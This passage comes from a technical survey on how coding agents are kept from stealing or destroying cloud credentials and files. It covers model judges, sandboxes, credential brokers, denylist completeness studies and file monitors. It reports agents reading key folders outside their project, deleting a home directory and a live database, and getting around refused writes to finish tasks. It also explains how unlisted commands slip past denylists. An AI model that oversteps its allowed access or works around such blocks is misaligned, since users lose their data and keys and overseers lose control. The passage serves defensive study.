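| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode did only slightly better than CARE on the development tasks, even though its judge reads the user's request and CARE doesn't. This suggests that for many harms the missing information is about the command's effects. Caper's judge blocked 61.8% of the harmless copies when it had only the conversation, because it had to guess what the tool would do. With the report, it blocked 1.0%. However, the request was the same in each pair of tasks, so understanding it couldn't improve a judge's score on the second test.

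Caper could help protect credentials because it records when a program opens a credential file, even if the command doesn't name the file. In one case, a project's script for checking software dependencies read a file of secrets and tried to connect to outside servers. The attempt failed inside the container, and Caper then blocked the script. Caper is less useful for commands that need to reach a real cloud service, because it can't undo a deletion on someone else's server. A hostile program might also detect the trial run and delay any harmful action until later, and neither set of tasks included such a program.

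### When a judge can overrule the rules

Liu and colleagues tested letting a model judge release commands that fixed rules had flagged. They had a language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, write 600 commands in response to requests for attacks, and ran them in an isolated container. They counted a command as harmful if a filter allowed it and it ran successfully.

| Filter | Commands blocked | Harm |
|---|---|---|
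| None | 0% | 74.83% |
| CARE's fixed rules alone | 54.00% | 37.33% |
| CARE with its model judge | 38.67% | 52.50% |

With fixed rules alone, CARE blocks every command that receives a warning. The judge released 92 commands that the rules would have blocked, and 91 of them ran successfully. The judge did no such harm in CARE's main test, so the judge's value depends heavily on which commands it receives.

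Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge was too lenient because it and the attacker phrase commands in similar ways. The two were the same model, and a different judge might have done better, but the paper doesn't test one in that role. It does test safety models from other companies working alone. Harm was about 70% with Meta's and OpenAI's models and 26.33% with IBM's. IBM's model blocked almost 72% of the commands, but the main test showed that it also stops a great deal of harmless work.

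CARE's judge isn't given the user's request. The result is therefore a good reason not to let a model overrule fixed rules based on the command alone, but it is weaker evidence against a judge that is given the request.

Claude Code limits this risk by still enforcing the user's explicit deny rules in auto mode, according to Anthropic's security documentation. Maria could therefore forbid her agent to read `~/.aws`, then copy the credentials file herself when she changes computers.

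## The case for sandboxes and short-lived credentials

Most filters and reviewers have to judge a command before it runs, so they can't tell that `npm test` will open `~/.aws/credentials`. Supporters of confinement would let the command run and have the operating system block that read. To limit the damage if confinement fails, they would also give the agent a credential that expires soon, grants few permissions, or is held by a separate program.

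### How a sandbox refuses to open a file

Normally, the kernel checks only the user's account when a program asks to open a file. A sandbox also restricts the process itself. On macOS, Claude Code and Codex use the built-in Seatbelt system, which checks each request against a set of rules. On Linux, they use bubblewrap, which runs a command with its own view of the file system that can leave out forbidden folders.

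The request reaches the kernel after the shell has expanded the command, so how the agent wrote the path no longer matters. Whether `cat`, a Python script or a test program tries to open Maria's credentials file, the kernel refuses. A program can't escape the limits by starting another one, because every descendant process inherits them. Wiesen explains this inheritance in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes it in Claude Code.

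A sandbox also helps with accidents. In the December 2025 case, where an agent's `rm` command included the user's home directory, a sandbox that allowed writes only in the project directory would have confined the deletion to that directory.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands and the programs they start. MCP servers and hooks run outside it with the user's full access. To sandbox everything, a user has to run Claude Code itself in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox program.

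### How network limits keep a secret on the machine

An attacker who uses a command to read a key still has to send it out. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file limits and network limits. Without network limits, an agent under an attacker's control could send out any key it can read. If only its network access were limited, the agent could change system files to regain that access.

On Linux, a sandboxed Claude Code command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox, so a command that ignores the proxy can't connect. The proxy compares the name of each requested server with the user's list.

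OpenAI's first Windows sandbox shows why the operating system has to enforce network restrictions. The prototype changed settings so that common network programs would try to connect to a dead address. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory", because a program could ignore the settings and open its own connection. The current version runs commands under a separate Windows account, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from that account.

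A sandbox that enforces its limits can still leak data if those limits are too broad. Anthropic warns that data can leak through a broad allowed domain such as `github.com`, and its proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default. The Nx attackers uploaded their victims' secrets to GitHub, which many developers would allow.

Network limits also don't keep a key out of the model's prompt. If a sandboxed `cat` displays the key, the harness sends that output to the model from outside the sandbox. The agent could then repeat the key in a file that Maria later publishes, or in a request from a web tool that the sandbox doesn't cover. Preventing sandboxed commands from reading the key is therefore safer than relying on network limits to stop it from leaking.

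### What Claude Code and Codex allow by default

The table compares how Claude Code and Codex limit shell commands. The Claude Code column is based on Anthropic's description and assumes the user has turned on the sandbox. The Codex column draws on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and *Sandbox*, and on Wiesen.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on from the start | No | Yes |
| Files that commands can read | The whole computer, except certain denied folders | Almost anywhere |
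| Files that commands can write | The project, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | The project and temporary folders, except a few protected paths such as `.git` |
| Network access | No sites allowed in advance | Off |
| When a command needs more | Claude Code seeks approval for the new site, or the agent retries the command outside the sandbox | Codex asks for approval |
| Native Windows | No sandbox | Its own sandbox |

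Cloud credential directories are readable by default in both products. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, from June 2026, named `~/.aws/credentials` as a file that sandboxed commands could read and advised users to block it. By October, Anthropic had added dedicated settings for protecting credentials, but there was still no built-in list of files to deny. Limits on writing don't prevent theft, because a thief only needs to read the key.

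By default, one Windows user can't read another's personal folder, so Codex's separate account would have had no access to Maria's `.aws` folder. But Wiesen explains that the sandbox needs to read as much as the real user can, because otherwise even simple file reads would often fail. OpenAI's setup program therefore gives the account permission to read the user's folder.

A small test suggests that agents do use this freedom. In *「git push が通らないので調べて」と頼むと、Codex は作業フォルダの外の ~/.ssh を読んだ*, suwa_nobu asked agents to find out why `git push` was failing. Codex read `~/.ssh`, a folder outside the project that holds login keys, while Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI did not read it without confirmation. This was one person's experiment, with fake keys and 60 runs, and SSH keys are more relevant to a failed push than cloud keys would be.

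Turning on Claude Code's sandbox can remove a check. In auto-allow mode, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt, including those the user would otherwise have to approve. Suppose Maria works in Manual mode and her agent proposes a Python script that happens to read `~/.aws`. She would have to approve the script if the sandbox were off, but with auto-allow and the default read access, it runs immediately and can read her keys. It still can't send them to a new site without approval.

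Users can close the gap in either product. In Claude Code, Maria can deny reads of `~/.aws`, or use a broader setting that blocks reads of her home directory and other places where users keep files, except for the project and some other exceptions. The broader setting is safer because she doesn't have to remember every credential folder, but it will probably break tools that keep their settings in the home directory.

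In Codex, a permission profile can do the same. OpenAI's example denies reads of the whole disk, then allows access to the project and a minimal set of system files. Profiles were in beta in July 2026, and they don't combine with Codex's older sandbox settings. If any configuration file Codex loads contains one of those settings, Codex normally ignores the profile, so a user could write a careful profile and still leave `~/.aws` readable.

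### What happens at the boundary

When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, where none of the sandbox's limits apply. In Manual mode the user decides whether to allow the retry, and in auto mode the model judge does. If the user has turned off approval requests, the retry runs automatically. An allow rule also approves the retry, so a rule that Maria wrote to avoid prompts for `curl` would also let `curl` run outside the sandbox.

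Users can disable these retries. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox when the sandbox is unavailable, but users can prevent it from starting in that case.

Codex has a similar weak point in its network settings. OpenAI says commands get unrestricted outbound access if a user turns on network access but not the separate proxy feature. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI (2026) describes a stricter policy that allows expected destinations, blocks some others, and asks for approval of unfamiliar ones.

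### Making the credential less valuable

Blocking `~/.aws` also stops the AWS command-line tool from using the keys stored there. This is fine for an agent that only fixes tests, but an agent that needs cloud access has to get a credential some other way. Maria can choose a credential that does less harm if it leaks.

A thief can use a temporary token only until it expires, and only for what its role permits. The role's limits matter even inside a sandbox. Researchers at BeyondTrust, a security company, found flaws in a software kit for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service that can run agents' code in isolation. The isolation held, but the researchers could run commands inside it and read the temporary credentials of the attached role. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* reports that the potential harm depended on that role's permissions.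 AWS has fixed the flaws. BeyondTrust advises customers to attach no role when the code doesn't need AWS.

A separate account or container can keep credentials out of an agent's reach. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) recommends opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials, because a project may run its own code as soon as the user trusts it. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while a setup script installs software, then removes them before the agent starts. A container helps much less if the user copies credentials into it. OpenAI warns that when Codex runs without its sandbox in a development container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's own login.

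**A broker that holds the key.** A broker is a program outside the sandbox that adds the real credential to the agent's requests. Claude Code can do this for AWS keys:

1. Claude Code gives sandboxed commands a placeholder in place of the access key ID and secret access key.
2. AWS's tool uses the placeholder to sign a request, as it would with a real key.
3. The proxy recognizes the placeholder, signs the request again with the real key, and forwards it if the destination is on the user's list.

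A program that copies the environment variables gets only the placeholders, which are useless on another computer. This works only if the proxy decrypts the agent's traffic, which requires an experimental setting. The proxy can't re-sign some requests, such as streaming uploads. On macOS, Claude Code can replace keys in environment variables but not in files, so it blocks all access to protected files.

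A broker can also limit what the agent does with the credential. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, the user's GitHub credential never enters the agent's virtual machine. Anthropic sends GitHub traffic through a proxy that adds the credential and blocks branch deletions.

The broker itself becomes a target because it holds the keys and controls where they go. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, which also keeps credentials in a proxy outside the sandbox. A change to a third-party add-on could make the proxy send a key to a destination the developer had never approved. Docker released a fix on November 30, 2026, and the published findings don't confirm widespread attacks.

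**Decoy keys.** A company can create an AWS key with no permissions, put it in `~/.aws/credentials` under a tempting name, and set an alarm for any attempt to use it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the key, so false alarms should be rare. The alarm would also reveal an agent that tries unfamiliar keys to finish a task, even if no outsider is involved. But a decoy doesn't block an attack, and the alarm goes off only when someone tries to use the key, not when they copy it. The company would then have to react within minutes to stop an attacker as fast as the one in the Sysdig case.

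### An agent that may read a storage bucket but not delete it

Suppose Maria wants her agent to summarize sales reports in an AWS storage bucket called `maria-reports`. Her own key can delete the bucket. She creates a role for the agent with this policy:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::maria-reports"
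    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::maria-reports/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Deny",
      "Action": ["s3:Delete*", "s3:PutObject"],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first two statements let the agent list the bucket and download its files. The third isn't strictly necessary, because AWS refuses anything that no policy allows. It guards against wider permissions that a colleague might later give the role in another policy, because a denial in AWS overrides any permission.

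| What the agent runs | Permission that AWS checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `aws s3 ls s3://maria-reports` | `s3:ListBucket` | Allowed |
| `aws s3 cp s3://maria-reports/october.csv .` | `s3:GetObject` | Allowed |
| `aws s3 rm s3://maria-reports/october.csv` | `s3:DeleteObject` | Refused |
| `aws s3 cp october.csv s3://maria-reports/` | `s3:PutObject` | Refused |
| A Python script that deletes `october.csv` | `s3:DeleteObject` | Refused |

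A pattern that forbids `aws s3 rm` would catch the third command but miss the script, whose command line might be only `python report.py`. AWS refuses both because it checks the requested action. The policy also has to block uploads, because uploading a file with the same name would replace the original report.

The role protects the bucket only if the agent can't use Maria's own key, so she denies sandboxed commands access to `~/.aws` and adds a matching rule for the agent's file tool. Before starting the agent, she gets temporary credentials for the new role, which last an hour by default, and puts them in environment variables. If she uses Claude Code, she can have it replace the credentials with placeholders. Finally, she allows network access only to Amazon's storage service and turns off retries outside the sandbox.

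The agent can now read every report but can't delete any. The reports could still leak, because their contents go into the model's prompt and Amazon's storage service also holds other customers' buckets. A list of allowed domains therefore can't guarantee that the data stays with Maria's company.

### The costs of confinement

Reading reports is an easy case, but an agent that has to deploy a website needs permission to change it, whatever the sandbox settings. One solution is to keep the deployment credential away from the agent. The agent proposes a code change, a person approves it, and a separate service with its own role publishes it. This adds a delay, and the reviewer still has to notice a harmful change. For simple inspection, OpenAI lets its engineers' agents run a few `kubectl` commands, such as those that display logs, outside the sandbox without approval. The role those commands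 run under then determines what the agent can see.

Sandboxes also break ordinary tools, which gives users a reason to turn them off. Anthropic lists Docker as incompatible with its sandbox and says `gcloud` and `terraform`, which manage cloud resources, may fail on macOS. It suggests exempting the failing tool, which then runs with the user's full access and stored credentials. The tools most likely to need an exemption therefore include some that can do the most damage in the cloud.

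Before OpenAI built its Windows sandbox, Wiesen writes, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or let Codex run everything without restrictions. A sandbox that interrupts too often could push people back to running Codex without restrictions. Companies can prevent this by making the sandbox compulsory, which in Claude Code also stops a downloaded project from exempting commands through its own settings file. But a compulsory sandbox will stop developers from working if the company doesn't first allow the folders and sites they need. Allowing one folder or site is also safer than exempting a whole tool.

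The hardest problem is an agent that misuses access it is supposed to have. A role that can update a website can also publish a broken version, and hiding the key doesn't prevent this because the broker will sign the harmful request too. Strands Box, a sandbox that AWS released as a developer preview in 2026, tries to address this with rules that depend on what the agent has already done. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), a rule can allow `git push` only after the tests pass, or block outgoing web requests after the agent reads customer data. The sandbox also signs AWS requests so that the agent never holds the key.

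These rules need more code than a simple sandbox. Marc Brooker, who wrote AWS's post on the design, acknowledges that a bug in that code could let an agent bypass the policy. The history the rules use also leaves out files that the user grants to the agent directly, so a rule about customer data would miss them.

A company can also prepare to undo damage to data in cloud storage. If Maria turns on versioning for her bucket, AWS keeps the old copy when someone overwrites or deletes a report. Deleting that old copy requires a separate permission, which she can withhold even from an agent that needs to change the files.

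## Can a list of forbidden commands be complete?

A denylist is complete for a particular harm if it stops every command that can cause that harm. Few people claim that real lists meet this standard. How much the gaps matter depends on how large they are, whether anyone could close them, and who chooses the commands.

### One effect, many commands

A rule describes a command's form, but the person who writes it wants to prevent an effect. Chen and Lin give the example of a GitHub project whose six rules block `cat`, `head`, `tail`, `less`, `more` and `grep` when the command mentions a `.env` file. The developers evidently wanted to keep the agent from displaying the secrets in that file. But many standard programs have documented ways to display a file, and some of them match none of the six rules.

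A list of forbidden commands can block less than it appears to. An appendix to *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) contains a Claude Code configuration meant to block all web access. Its denylist names two built-in web tools and three download programs, but an allow rule lets every other shell command run without review. The configuration also turns on the sandbox, which probably does more than the list to keep the agent offline.

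Chen and Lin define completeness in terms of operations, which are changes in the state of the machine, such as a file disappearing or its contents appearing on the screen. A list fully blocks an operation if it matches every command on the machine that performs the operation, and blocks it incompletely if it matches only some of them. A list can therefore become incomplete when someone installs a new program, even if the list hasn't changed.

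### A test of 1,709 lists

To find out how common such gaps are, Chen and Lin collected 1,709 denylists from GitHub: 1,000 for Claude Code, 573 for OpenCode and 136 for Codex. The lists contained 13,332 rules in total. Chen and Lin studied seven file operations: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership.

Their program, ShellSieve, looks for missed commands in four steps:

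1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads a program's documentation and proposes arguments that would make it perform one of the seven operations.
2. ShellSieve runs the proposed command on temporary files in a sandbox and checks the result. For reading, it puts a random marker in a file and looks for that marker in the output. For deletion, it checks whether the file is gone.
3. If the check fails, the model receives the error message and can correct its proposal, up to five times.
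4. ShellSieve tests the commands on each denylist in the same way to find out which operations the list blocks. It then looks for unlisted commands that perform the same operations.

Every gap that ShellSieve reports is a command that worked on the test machine, a standard installation of Debian Linux. The search took three hours and cost $25 in model fees, which an attacker could easily afford.

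Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that blocked at least one command for it missed another command that performs the same operation. The problem occurred with all three agents. Lists from popular projects sometimes did better, but only 11 projects in the sample had 1,000 or more GitHub stars.

The next table shows how many commands an author would have to add to block each operation fully.

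| Operation | Average number of commands to add | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | 217 | 200–222 |
| Creating a file | 98 | 63–180 |
| Writing to a file | 97 | 5–106 |
| Deleting a file | 54 | 38–58 |
| Copying a file | 39 | 27–40 |
| Changing ownership | 11 | 7–12 |
| Changing permissions | 3 | 1–13 |

A careful author could plausibly add three commands that change permissions. Reading is the operation that matters most for cloud credentials, and it has by far the most gaps.

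The figures could be too low or too high. The model may have missed some commands, so Chen and Lin treat their results as a lower limit. But they also had to infer what each author wanted to prevent, and they assumed that an author who blocks a command wants to block the file operations it performs. This makes sense for the six rules about `.env` files, but less so for a rule that forbids Python to keep the agent from running arbitrary code. ShellSieve would treat that rule as an attempt to block reading, writing and deleting, and then count the list as incomplete because other programs can still do those things. The rates are therefore probably too high for some lists.

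Lists written by professionals also have gaps. Claude Code's auto mode uses a built-in list to recognize allow rules that are too broad. Chen and Lin found that this list omitted a standard program that can run arbitrary code, and they reported the gap to Anthropic. It matters only if a user has allowed that program.

### Why the gaps exist

Chen and Lin tested three explanations. They regard two as confirmed and one as rejected, although their evidence is weaker than that suggests.

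The first explanation is that authors don't know the missing commands exist. If so, obscure commands should be missing more often than popular ones. A survey of Debian users' installed software supports this for most operations, but popularity made almost no difference for deletion, which more lists cover than any other operation.

Another explanation is that list authors deliberately leave out programs with several uses, because blocking them would interfere with ordinary work. Programs that perform more than one of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for programs that perform only one. But a program with several abilities has more chances to get past a list even if nobody left it out on purpose. The result shows that versatile programs account for many gaps, but not why the lists omit them.

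Chen and Lin reject the explanation that list writers overlook commands whose apparent purpose hides what they can do. They checked popular short summaries of each command's most common uses. Of the commands whose summary mentioned the operation, 40.1% were confirmed gaps, compared with 5.7% of the others. They conclude that what the missing commands can do is plainly documented. However, a program whose summary mentions reading can almost certainly read files, while many other programs can't, so we would expect a large difference regardless of what the list writers knew. A fairer test would compare only programs that can perform the operation.

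These explanations call for different remedies. If authors don't know about a program, they can find it with a tool like ShellSieve. If a program is both useful and dangerous, adding its name to the list also blocks the useful work.

*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* describes a denylist that grew from 14 rules to 586 over five weeks, all to protect two paths. Four successive revisions added 118, 13, 4 and 0 new command names. The decline could mean that the people writing the list had run out of names they knew, rather than that the list was nearly complete. The final list had 145 names, but Chen and Lin's results suggest that more than 200 programs on an ordinary Debian machine can read a file.

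The last revision fixed a different kind of mistake. Fifteen commands already on the list had rules for the protected folder but none for the protected file. The group now generates all its rules from one inventory of protected paths. This prevents the mistake, but the list will still lack any command that nobody has thought of.

### When the command doesn't contain the action

Even a list of every program on the machine would have gaps, because many programs are designed to run other code. For example, `npm test` may run a script that deletes files or reads `~/.aws`, and neither action would be visible in the command itself.

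*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 52 of them, one cause was a filter that checked the command's text but not its effect.

A filter could try to read scripts as well as commands. But Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will do a particular thing, such as delete a file.

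Suppose a checker could always determine whether a script will delete a file. For any calculation that doesn't touch files, we could write a script that performs the calculation and then deletes a file. The script reaches the deletion only if the calculation ends, so the checker could determine whether any such calculation will end. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every calculation, so the checker can't exist.

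The theorem rules out a filter that is right about every script, but a filter can still refuse every script it can't show to be harmless. This is safe but blocks some harmless scripts. A filter can also accept only a simpler language, as ShellPlan does, or leave the decision to a sandbox.

Another option is to describe the effect in words and let a model decide whether a command matches. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested this with rules such as "permanently deletes data" and "reads credential material". Most of the models were decision models, which return a probability for each rule instead of text. With one-sentence definitions, a model called Jev 1.14 had a detection rate of 89.3%. Adding examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover raised the rate to 98.2%.

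Beno then replaced the names of commands, options and paths in the examples with general descriptions. The detection rates of the ten strongest models changed by half a percentage point or less, while six weaker models lost 2 to 10 points. The strong models could evidently identify what the commands do without a list of names, so general descriptions are a promising option for authors who don't know every command.

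It doesn't solve the problem of actions hidden in files. In the main test, the models saw only the proposed action and a few facts about its setting, and the scores excluded cases that couldn't be decided from this information. When Beno cut 20 long actions to their first 16 kilobytes, the hazard detection rate of ten models fell from 100% to 65.2%, because the missing text contained the evidence. A short command that starts a long script could hide even more. The commands were also synthetic, none of the tests measured resistance to a determined attacker, and Beno works for a company developing a product based on such rules.

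### Accidents and adversaries

Chen and Lin conclude that a list that incompletely blocks an operation "provides no effective protection". This holds for the adversary they assume, who knows the list and needs only one command it misses.

A command that the list misses still goes to a reviewer unless an allow rule covers it. Chen and Lin give this review little weight because users approve most requests, and Anthropic's experiment with paid testers supports their view.

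In an accident, nobody chooses the command to avoid the list, so the list's effectiveness depends on how often an agent's harmful mistakes take a form it covers. To take invented numbers, suppose 200 programs on Maria's machine can display a file, and her list covers 6 of them. If agents use those 6 in 95 of every 100 accidental reads, the list stops 95% of the accidents while covering only 3% of the programs. An adversary would use one of the other 194, which the list would not stop. Chen and Lin counted the commands that could cause harm, not how often agents use them, so their results don't measure how well a list works against mistakes.

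Some tools are designed to guard against mistakes. According to its documentation, *destructive_command_guard 0.4.2*, a hook that blocks dangerous commands in Claude Code and other agents, is meant to protect work from accidental deletion. If an attacker could get around it, that would be a serious limit, but it wouldn't show that the tool fails to prevent accidents.

Public reports suggest that mistakes cause much of the actual damage. Zhong and colleagues identified a wrong action by the model as a cause in 130 of their 290 reports, and prompt injection in 21. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogs 199 incidents involving AI agents. Of these, 72 caused harm outside a test, most often data loss (32 cases), and 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on released products.

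*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which has 487 records, separates actual harm from demonstrated abilities. An agent on the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, which counts as actual harm. Researchers showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, which counts as a demonstrated ability because no customer is known to have been harmed. Counting both kinds together would make attacks look more common in practice than the records show.

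Still, public reports probably understate theft, because a developer quickly notices a missing home directory but may never notice a copied key. In 8% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell what the user knew, the user remained unaware, typically because credentials had leaked silently. The case for a short list is therefore stronger for deletion than for cloud credentials. A rule about `~/.aws` can still stop an agent from displaying a key while it investigates a login error, but it offers little protection against deliberate theft.

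Agents that keep trying after a refusal fall between accidents and attacks. Lim and Neo (2026) found in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* that agents with no harmful goal sometimes get around a refused write to finish their task. The 95% in Maria's example therefore applies only to the agent's first attempt.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could use recordings of real agent sessions to measure how well denylists protect against accidents. They would identify the commands that caused harm, without looking at any denylist, and then check how many of those commands each list matches. They could test the lists that Chen and Lin have already collected, and also count the harmless commands that each list stops.

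Suitable recordings exist. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions, with about 2 million tool calls, from developers who agreed to publish them. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines sessions from an earlier stage of that collection with sessions from another source, for a total of 20,574 across 1,639 code repositories.

The measurement would still be difficult. A recording contains the command and its output but may not show every file the command changed. People who publish their sessions may be more experienced than other users, or more careful about what their agents can access. Serious accidents may also be too rare to distinguish a good list from a mediocre one. If one session in 2,000 ended in a serious loss, 20,574 sessions would contain only about ten.

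Records of refused commands can't by themselves show whether a list is complete. They omit the harmful commands that the list missed, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* sorts its 64 refusals by cause. Boundaries on where the agent could work accounted for 28, and rules against destructive commands for 26. Only four concerned the protected files, and five were deliberate tests. We don't know how many of the 26 would have caused damage. One common pattern was a rebuild that began by deleting the old build folder, which is normal work.

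### Refusing everything that isn't listed

The alternative to a longer denylist is to refuse by default and list only what the agent may do. A forgotten entry then interrupts the agent's work instead of letting a dangerous command through. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* points to type enforcement, a method from 1985 that works this way. A table specifies what each program may do to each type of file, and the system refuses anything the table omits. An auditor can check the whole policy by reading the table, which is impractical with a denylist of 586 rules. But setting up type enforcement on Linux requires administrator rights that many users of shared machines don't have.

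Default refusal works well against programs that nobody thought of. It works less well against versatile programs, because an agent that builds software needs permission to run the build tool, which can run almost anything. The same group classified 15 ways in which a protected file's contents could reach its agent. The permission rules covered three and the sandbox covered nine, including two that the rules also covered. Neither covered the other five, which all relied on programs that the agent already had permission to use. The analysis is based mostly on documentation and settings rather than testing, but it shows why an allowlist of program names isn't complete protection either.

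Strict restrictions also make agents less successful. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks with and without a strict security policy. The policy removed administrator rights, allowed connections only to listed sites, and made most of the file system read-only. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. The operating system enforced the policy, so these results don't directly measure the effect of an allowlist of commands.

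Much of the loss in success may come from removing administrator's rights. Davidovich and colleagues report separate success rates for that step for the agents with the smallest and largest increases in cost:

| Agent | No restrictions | No administrator's rights | Full strict policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna with Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Grok 4.5 with Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |

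Once these agents lost administrator's rights, the limits on files and the network made little further difference to their success. An agent on a developer's computer often runs without those rights, so adding the other limits might reduce the number of tasks it completes by less than the headline figures suggest. They could still raise the cost of running it. Grok's total cost for the 89 tasks rose from $46.20 to $81.59 without administrator's rights, and to $123.49 under the full policy.

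Some of the loss was unavoidable because seven of the 89 tasks required something the policy forbids. The other 82 remained possible, although 32 needed a non-standard solution. The agents were not given a description of the policy and discovered each limit only when an action failed. Telling them the limits in advance might prevent some of the wasted attempts.

Restrictions that block too much can leave users with less protection. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Fixed policies that were too loose or too strict contributed to 130 of the 290 reports.

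Their own system, YoloFS, tries to avoid this by making decisions when a program opens a file. If any command tries to access a sensitive location that no rule covers yet, YoloFS asks the user. It keeps file changes separate until the user accepts them, so most commands can run without approval. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful changes, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, YoloFS held the changes for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and needed fewer responses from the user.

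A YoloFS rule that denies access to `~/.aws` therefore doesn't need a list of the programs that can read it. But YoloFS, like Caper, can't reverse a deletion in Maria's cloud storage.

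## How often would a warning be right?

A filter that catches more dangerous commands usually stops more harmless ones too, and developers who keep getting false alarms stop reading the warnings or turn the filter off. So a filter's precision, the share of its warnings that are right, matters. Precision depends on both the filter and how rare dangerous commands are.

### A credential path as a warning sign

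The simplest sign that a command threatens cloud keys is that it names a folder like `~/.aws`. The table compares this sign with whether the command misuses a credential.

| | Misuses a credential | Doesn't misuse a credential |
|---|---|---|
| Names a credential path | `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, when the task was to fix a test | `ls ~/.aws`, to find out whether Maria has set up the AWS tool |
| Doesn't name one | An `aws` command that deletes storage Maria wanted to keep | `aws s3 ls`, to list her storage |

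A rule that stops every command naming the path works correctly for `cat` and `aws s3 ls` but not for the other two commands, and both of those kinds turn up in ordinary work.

Developers often have good reasons to look in the folder. *Priority of credentials read by the AWS CLI*, an article on AWS's help site, re:Post, is for people whose tool ignored the credentials they had set up or ran under a role they didn't intend. If Maria asked an agent to investigate such a problem, it would sensibly start by checking which files and profiles exist. A narrower rule could cover the files that hold secrets but not the settings, though someone would then have to keep the list of secret files complete.

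The opposite error, a missed warning, follows from how AWS's tool finds its keys. According to AWS's documentation, the tool first checks the options in the command, then environment variables, then two ways of assuming a role, and then the file `~/.aws/credentials`. It uses the profile named `default` unless the user chooses another. If none of the earlier sources supplies a credential, `aws s3 ls` opens Maria's key file, even though the command doesn't contain the file's path.

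Because of the same order, one command can use different credentials at different times. If Maria has put a limited role's temporary credentials in environment variables, `aws` uses those. In a new terminal without the variables, the same command uses her own, more powerful key. A filter that checks only the command's text can't distinguish these cases.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent runs 10,000 commands, of which 10 misuse a credential. The rule flags 6 of those 10 because they name the path, along with 40 harmless commands that also name it. It catches 60% of the misuse and wrongly stops only 0.4% of the harmless commands, but its precision is 13%, because just 6 of its 46 alarms are right.

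The main test of CARE, the scoring filter, shows that the filter catches most attacks on credentials, but it provides almost no evidence of how often the credential rule would interrupt someone who works with AWS every day. CARE denies any command that it recognizes as reading or writing a secret-bearing path. It wrongly denied only 3 of the 329 harmless commands, so at most 3 of them can have read or written a path that it recognized as secret-bearing.

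### What file monitors and cloud logs add

Since the command's text leaves out so much, a company could monitor the credential file or activity in the cloud. Both methods detect things that a command filter misses, though usually too late to prevent them.

Falco is an open-source program that monitors events on Linux machines and raises an alert when one matches a rule. Falco's *Default Rules* include one that fires when `grep` or `find` starts with arguments that point to AWS keys. Because Falco checks each program as it starts, it can catch a search that a script launches, which a filter would miss if it read only the agent's command, such as `npm test`. The rule doesn't monitor the credentials file itself, so it won't catch a program that just opens it. According to its description, the rule is a baseline against unsophisticated attackers, and other ways of reading files "could go unnoticed".

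Other rules do watch files. One Falco rule fires when a program opens a sensitive file for reading, unless the program is on a long list of exceptions that includes package managers and shells. Elastic's *Sensitive Identity File Open by Suspicious Process via Auditd* uses the Linux audit service, which can record every time a program opens a watched file, such as one containing a Kubernetes access token.

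| Control | What it checks | When |
|---|---|---|
| Command filter | The text of the proposed command | Before the command runs |
| Falco's AWS credentials rule | The name and arguments of each `grep` or `find` | When the program starts |
| Audit rule on a file | Which program opened the file | When it opens the file |
| Cloud audit log | Requests made with the credential | When a request reaches the provider |

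A file monitor can detect access to the credentials file even when the command doesn't include the file's path. But it can't distinguish legitimate use from misuse. AWS's tool may open the file for every routine command, so a monitor has to exempt the tool or raise an alarm each time. Once exempt, the tool can delete Maria's storage without triggering the rule. Monitoring works better for programs that have no reason to open the file, such as a test runner.

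Alerts can also arrive late. Elastic's *AWS Credentials Searched For Inside A Container* describes a rule that runs every five minutes and checks the last nine minutes of activity. The attacker in the Sysdig case gained full control in less than ten minutes, so waiting for this rule to run could use up half of that time. The rule can also raise false alarms, because it matches any search for the text `access_key`, including a developer's search through their own code.

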